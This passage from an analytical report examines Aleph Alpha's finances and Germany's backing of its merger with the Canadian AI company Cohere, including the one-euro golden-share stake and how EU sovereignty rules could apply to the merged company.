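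F13 explains very little of the €72.5 million in sales that Aleph Alpha made over these two years. Even if the company had received the state's entire 2024 development budget for F13, that would have been about 2.4% of its sales that year. The investors are a likelier source. In 2023 they guaranteed about €56 million in revenue, and if they had used the whole guarantee by the end of 2025, their purchases would make up roughly three-quarters of the two-year total. The accounts do not show how much they actually bought, or how Aleph Alpha books the money from the Schwarz foundation. Without a breakdown, the growth in sales is weak evidence that Aleph Alpha had found a market beyond its own shareholders.

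Andrulis had wanted the administration to be what German industrial policy calls an anchor customer, a large and reliable early buyer whose orders help a supplier grow. F13 was much too small for that. It gave Aleph Alpha a well-known reference, which probably helped in sales talks with other authorities, but it could not fund a company that spent €78 million in 2025.

Aleph Alpha had €67.8 million in the bank and almost no bank debt, so it was not close to insolvency. But its cash had fallen by €25 million within a year, and at that rate the rest would have lasted until the second half of 2028. Given these figures, the new management's job cuts in early 2026 and the search for a larger partner make sense.

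### Other suppliers, same argument

The state never committed itself to one company, and it also backed the consortium behind the open model Soofi S. Unlike an order for PhariaAI, this support does not give the state a finished product for its offices, but anyone can use the resulting model, including Aleph Alpha's competitors. If the aim is to keep the ability to build models in Germany, funding an open model is arguably more direct, and it does not depend on who owns a particular start-up.

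The more prominent alternative was the French company Mistral. In November 2025 the German and French governments said they wanted a strategic partnership with Mistral and the software group SAP. 环球网's *德国退出示范项目，因为欧洲“AI独苗”靠不住？* (2026), a Chinese report based largely on the German newspaper Die Welt, lists plans for AI software for public administration, AI agents for authorities, joint innovation labs, and AI for managing public finances. The reasoning was the same as for Aleph Alpha, that public administration would serve as a showcase. The four parties intended to sign a binding framework agreement by mid-2026.

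They did not sign it. On 9 October 2026 Die Welt reported that the federal government had left the project. A government spokesperson said there were no plans to buy from Mistral and that the companies would develop the idea themselves. heise online's *Digitalministerium stellt klar* (2026) reports that the digital ministry objected within days, saying that there had been no withdrawal, that the cooperation continued unchanged and that the government was still counting on European AI.

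The AfD's parliamentary group then asked the government about the supposed withdrawal, as the Bundestag's *KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP thematisiert* (2026) records. The government replied that it had only signed a letter of intent to explore whether closer cooperation was possible, according to the Bundestag's *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP* (2026), published on 3 December. This partly reconciles the two versions from October, because a government with no binding commitment can stop planning purchases without withdrawing from anything. Either way, a year after the announcement Mistral had a declaration from two governments but no German order under it.

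Neither the government nor Mistral explained why the agreement had stalled. SAP would not comment on the talks but said its own cooperation with Mistral was unaffected. According to 环球网, one explanation in the European press was that Aleph Alpha and Cohere had merged, which gave the German public sector another supplier of sovereign AI.

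## Why did the German government back a Canadian takeover?

The German government wanted an AI supplier that was much bigger than Aleph Alpha and neither American nor Chinese. It accepted Canadian control of the merged company in return for promises about research, jobs and hosting in Germany. In November 2026 it moved to secure such promises with a one-euro stake in Cohere, but the digital ministry did not specify in its statement what powers the stake carries.

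### From a technology alliance to a merger

The two governments were cooperating on AI before the companies announced anything. They launched a Canada–Germany Digital Alliance on 8 December 2025. Cohere had entered the Bundestag's lobby register (Lobbyregister) three days earlier, though it declared no lobbying costs for that year. The timing suggests that Cohere expected to have business in Berlin, but does not show that it had any part in the alliance.

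On 14 February 2026, at the Munich Security Conference, Karsten Wildberger and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, signed a declaration of intent on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance. *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) lists the areas of cooperation as secure computing capacity, research and its commercial use, and specialist training. The announcement did not mention Cohere or Aleph Alpha, but the two companies had reportedly been negotiating since the start of the year, and in January the Schwarz Group had bought Bosch's shares in Aleph Alpha to gain more influence.

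Handelsblatt then reported that the digital ministry had pressed for a merger and that the government meant to become a key customer of the new company. According to heise online's summary of the report, people in government called the deal strategically important for Germany. The government wanted some of the development work to stay in the country and the company to use data centres under European law, out of reach of other states. Neither company would confirm the talks, and much of the report rests on unnamed sources. But Wildberger told the newspaper on the record that a merger would be "a very strong signal", which suggests he was more than an observer.

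The companies announced their plan in Berlin on 24 April, with both ministers present. "A global AI champion will emerge," Wildberger said, according to heise's *AI Collaboration*. The press release described the deal as joining forces, but Cohere's finance chief, Francois Chadwick, was more direct, telling Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) of Reuters, "We are bringing Aleph Alpha into Cohere."

On 16 September the companies signed a binding agreement. Cohere said the merged company would use the Cohere name worldwide, employ more than 1,000 people and keep Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research centre. Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, is to become Cohere's chief operating officer when the deal closes.

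### The terms

| | April 2026 | By late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation of Cohere | $6.8 billion (from August 2025) | About 35.7 billion Canadian dollars (€24 billion) |
| Headquarters | Toronto | Toronto and Berlin |
| Schwarz Group's investment | €500 million promised | Leads a round of up to 7 billion Canadian dollars; its own share is undisclosed |
| German state | Political support | One-euro stake approved, larger one under review |
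| Official approval | Still needed | Still outstanding in September; no later news of it |

The companies did not disclose a price. Mukherjee and Pasquini cite a Handelsblatt report that Cohere's shareholders would get about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. At Cohere's last valuation before the announcement, that split valued Aleph Alpha at roughly $750 million. In September, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) gave a much larger figure, which presumably describes the two companies together. Aleph Alpha had sales of only €41.5 million in 2025.

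Aleph Alpha was clearly the weaker party in the deal. Its sales were about a fifth of Cohere's, which were around $240 million in 2025, but its owners got only a ninth as many shares as Cohere's. A euro of Aleph Alpha's sales therefore counted for about half as much as a euro of Cohere's. This is plausible for a company with growing losses that may have sold much of its output to its own investors. The investor newsletter hightechinvesting calls the deal a bailout in *Aleph Alpha & Cohere*, but that seems too strong, since Aleph Alpha was not close to insolvency.

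Cohere announced its new financing round on 29 October. A dpa-AFX report carried by BÖRSE ONLINE names the Schwarz Group as the lead investor and the Canadian government and the American chipmaker Nvidia as participants. Cohere (2026) gave 7 billion Canadian dollars (about €4.7 billion) as the target for the round. dpa-AFX corrected its report, which had originally credited the Schwarz Group with an investment of "billions". Schwarz may well have put in more than the €500 million it promised in April, but the published figures do not prove it. The April commitment was for "structured financing", which means funding with special conditions or a mix of debt and shares, so not all of it necessarily went into equity.

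If Cohere raises the full amount and the valuation includes the new money, the investors in the round will own about a fifth of the company. The stake going to Aleph Alpha's owners would fall from 10% to about 8% but would still be worth nearly €2 billion on paper, which helps to explain why they agreed to the deal.

The main uncertainty is whether regulators will approve the merger. Cohere said in September that the deal still needed final regulatory approvals. ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse* reports that the companies expected to complete it in 2026. dpa's report of 26 November still describes the merger as agreed and mentions no regulatory clearance.

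### The government's reasons

Scale was the most obvious reason. Aleph Alpha was losing money, and its 2023 financing had included only €110 million in equity. Cohere's October target is more than 40 times that. No German ministry was offering Aleph Alpha anything similar, and its private shareholders evidently preferred to put new money into a larger company.

Even so, the merger added a fairly small company to a medium-sized one, and the result is small by the standards of its field. Goldman (2026) writes in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* that Cohere has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, told dpa in October that the company meant to compete at the technological frontier, and the new money makes this less far-fetched than it was in April.

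The choice of partner was also political. Mukherjee and Pasquini report that Wildberger, speaking in Berlin, called for partnerships that would let Germany take a different course from the United States. Solomon described governments and businesses as caught between "a hyperscaler or hegemon", meaning the American cloud giants or China. The reasoning is that countries such as Germany and Canada cannot each pay for a competitive AI industry but might manage it together. Goldman cites Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, who argues that such "middle powers" need a niche in the AI economy, access to computing power and protection against AI-powered threats. Cohere and Aleph Alpha offer a possible niche in regulated industries but do much less to secure computing power, because the chips are still American.

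Mistral could have been a partner inside the EU. It is subject to European law and was valued at $14 billion in September 2025, about twice as much as Cohere at the time. But the government did not have to choose between them. It was also pursuing its plan with France, Mistral and SAP, and according to BMDS that partnership was to be open to other European suppliers. Buying from Mistral would not have helped Aleph Alpha, however. The merger with Cohere gave the company a future and spared the government the failure of a start-up that ministers had praised for three years. No minister gave this as a reason, but it must have made the deal more attractive.

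Finally, the government wanted to keep work in Germany. MLex's *Cohere-Aleph Alpha merger ‘strong signal for Germany as an AI hub’* (2026) reports that Wildberger called the merger a strong signal for the country as an AI hub. Gomez promised that Aleph Alpha would add staff as part of Cohere. The second headquarters looks like a real concession, since heise reported in April that the head office would stay in Toronto, and by September Berlin and Toronto were presented as equals.

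These are good aims for industrial policy. Researchers in Heidelberg keep skills in the country and may found the next company. But their presence does not give a German ministry any control over the products they work on, and that control was the point of sovereign AI as Aleph Alpha had sold it.

### What Cohere gained

Cohere preferred to buy a German company rather than sell its software to German customers from Canada. Its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, explained to Hemmadi (2026), in *Cohere’s Aleph Alpha deal sets the stage for a major sovereign AI*, that each new market needs local engineers who can adapt the systems to a client, and that taking over an existing team is faster than hiring one. Gomez also valued Aleph Alpha's experience with small language models and European languages.

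Access to public buyers was probably worth more to Cohere than Aleph Alpha's technology. Aleph Alpha had long-standing contacts in German ministries and state governments, and the German military already used its technology. Cohere was new to the German market and would have needed years to build similar references. It had only recently won its first significant contract from Canada's federal government. The German government reportedly intended to become a key customer, which made the deal more attractive, but the federal AI cloud contract went to other companies only a month after the April announcement.

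Cohere also gained the Schwarz Group as an investor, host and potential customer. The group had already introduced Aleph Alpha's tools in its own operations. According to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the merged company will offer its products to European customers on STACKIT. heise judged that the deal would probably not have happened without Schwarz. The group has a clear commercial interest in the deal, since every authority that runs Cohere's software on STACKIT also pays Schwarz for the cloud.

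How much of Aleph Alpha's technology will survive is less certain. In April Pineau said it was too early to say whether Cohere would keep it, and that the companies would spend the next few months "digging down into the code". Reuters reported that month that Aleph Alpha had given up developing large language models, but the release of Kolibri in October showed that it could still build one. It is unclear whether Cohere, which has its own family of models called Command, will pay for a successor in Heidelberg.

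### The one-euro stake

In its September press release, Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". These safeguards became partly clearer on 26 November, when the digital ministry confirmed a *Der Spiegel* report that the federal government would take a stake in Cohere for a symbolic euro. *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* (Knauth, 2026), based on dpa's coverage, reports that the finance ministry had approved the purchase and that the stake carries far-reaching special rights.

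At October's valuation one euro buys about a 24-billionth of Cohere, so one euro of ordinary shares would give the state no influence. But a company can create a special share, which lawyers call a golden share, and state in its articles that certain decisions need the holder's consent. Shareholders can also agree on such rights by contract. The holder's power depends on the wording of the articles or contract, regardless of the amount invested. Typical rights are a veto over a sale of the company or a move of its headquarters, a seat on the board, and access to internal information.

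When Japan's Nippon Steel took over U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government received a golden share that lets it block, among other things, moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or transferring production abroad. Germany was also letting a foreign company buy one it considered strategic, and wanted a say afterwards.

The public details of the German arrangement are much thinner. A ministry spokesperson spoke of "concrete governance guarantees" that protect the goal of digital sovereignty. Cohere also commits itself to the following:

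- helping to make Germany more competitive in AI
- securing jobs in Germany
- securing research and development there
- securing investment there

Knauth's report does not name any of the special rights, so it is unclear whether the government can veto anything, whether it gets a board seat, or how long its rights last. The commitments, as reported, include no number of jobs, sum of money or deadline, and no penalty if Cohere breaks them. A commitment to help make a country more competitive is so vague that Cohere could hardly fail to meet it.

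The details of the guarantees would matter most in a crisis. If an American company offered to buy Cohere in 2029, for example, a veto over a change of control would let the German government stop the sale or set conditions. If the government had only a promise to secure research in Heidelberg, the buyer could keep the laboratory open and move everything else under American law. Other useful terms would be a right to the models' weights and source code if Cohere withdrew from Germany, and an obligation to keep supporting the systems that authorities already run. The government may have negotiated all of this, but outsiders cannot check.

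The ministry said that the government was examining a further holding, which *1-Euro-Beteiligung* (2026) describes as considerably larger. A bigger investment would give the state ordinary votes and a share of any profit, but it would put public money at risk at a valuation about four times that of August 2025. The Canadian government has already invested an undisclosed amount in the financing round.

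### Is the merged company sovereign for Germany?

The merged company is not sovereign by the strict definition, which rules out dependence on a foreign supplier. In April, heise wrote that the Canadians would "clearly have the say", and their reported 90% share supports this. Although the company has two headquarters and Wildberger joked that it had "German-Canadian citizenship", Cohere's management and majority owners will decide which models to develop and which products to drop.

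Supporters have a better case on the use of the system. A German authority can run Cohere's software on STACKIT or on its own machines, even offline, without sending its data to Toronto. This protects confidential files almost regardless of who owns the software company, provided that Cohere has no remote access. But Mistral's software or an American open-weight model would offer the same protection on the same servers, so hosting is a weak argument for this particular merger.

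The case for relying on a trusted ally depends on what happens when the two countries' interests diverge. Canada is a NATO member, has a trade agreement with the EU and has its own reasons to reduce its dependence on the United States. A Canadian government is much less likely than an American one to use access to AI as leverage against Germany. But Canada is also a smaller customer for American technology and has less power to resist pressure from Washington. Nvidia is an investor in Cohere, and Oracle and Salesforce are among its partners. The CLOUD Act can apply to foreign companies that do enough business in the United States, so Canadian ownership alone does not rule out an American order for data that Cohere controls. Hosting the data with STACKIT and giving Cohere no access to it protects it more reliably than Canadian ownership does.

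Before the merger, the risk was that a German supplier would run out of money or fall too far behind to be useful. The supplier now has money, but its main owners are abroad and the state relies on guarantees that it has not explained in public. Some of the remaining German influence belongs to the Schwarz Group, a private company whose interests will not always match the government's.

### How European rules could affect Cohere

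According to heise, the companies promised to respect European wishes on sovereignty, but there were no standardised rules for doing so when they announced the merger. The European Commission planned to propose a Cloud and AI Development Act at the end of May, which heise said could set criteria that cloud and AI providers must meet before they can work for public administrations or critical services. The heise report gave no threshold for foreign ownership, and Cohere's prospects depend heavily on how such a law defines control.

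Cohere would do well under a test based on where the data are and who operates the servers, because STACKIT is German, but a test based on who owns the AI supplier would be much harder to pass. France already limits foreign ownership of cloud providers that want its SecNumCloud security certificate. Shareholders based outside the EU may hold no more than 24% individually and 39% together. If the EU applied similar limits to AI companies, Cohere would almost certainly fail to meet them, even with a headquarters in Berlin and the Schwarz Group as a large investor. If the limits covered only the cloud operator, STACKIT could meet them and run Cohere's software under licence.

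The one-euro stake would not change the ownership figures, but it might help under a looser test of effective control, especially if it lets the German government block orders from a foreign state. A third possibility is a rule that treats companies from trusted countries as if they were European. Solomon's remark in Berlin that Canada wants "access to markets where our values are shared" suggests it may want such a rule.

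Cohere would benefit most from a law that excludes its American competitors but admits Canadian companies. The German government votes on EU laws in the Council, and its support for the merger gives it a reason to want an exception for Canadian companies too.
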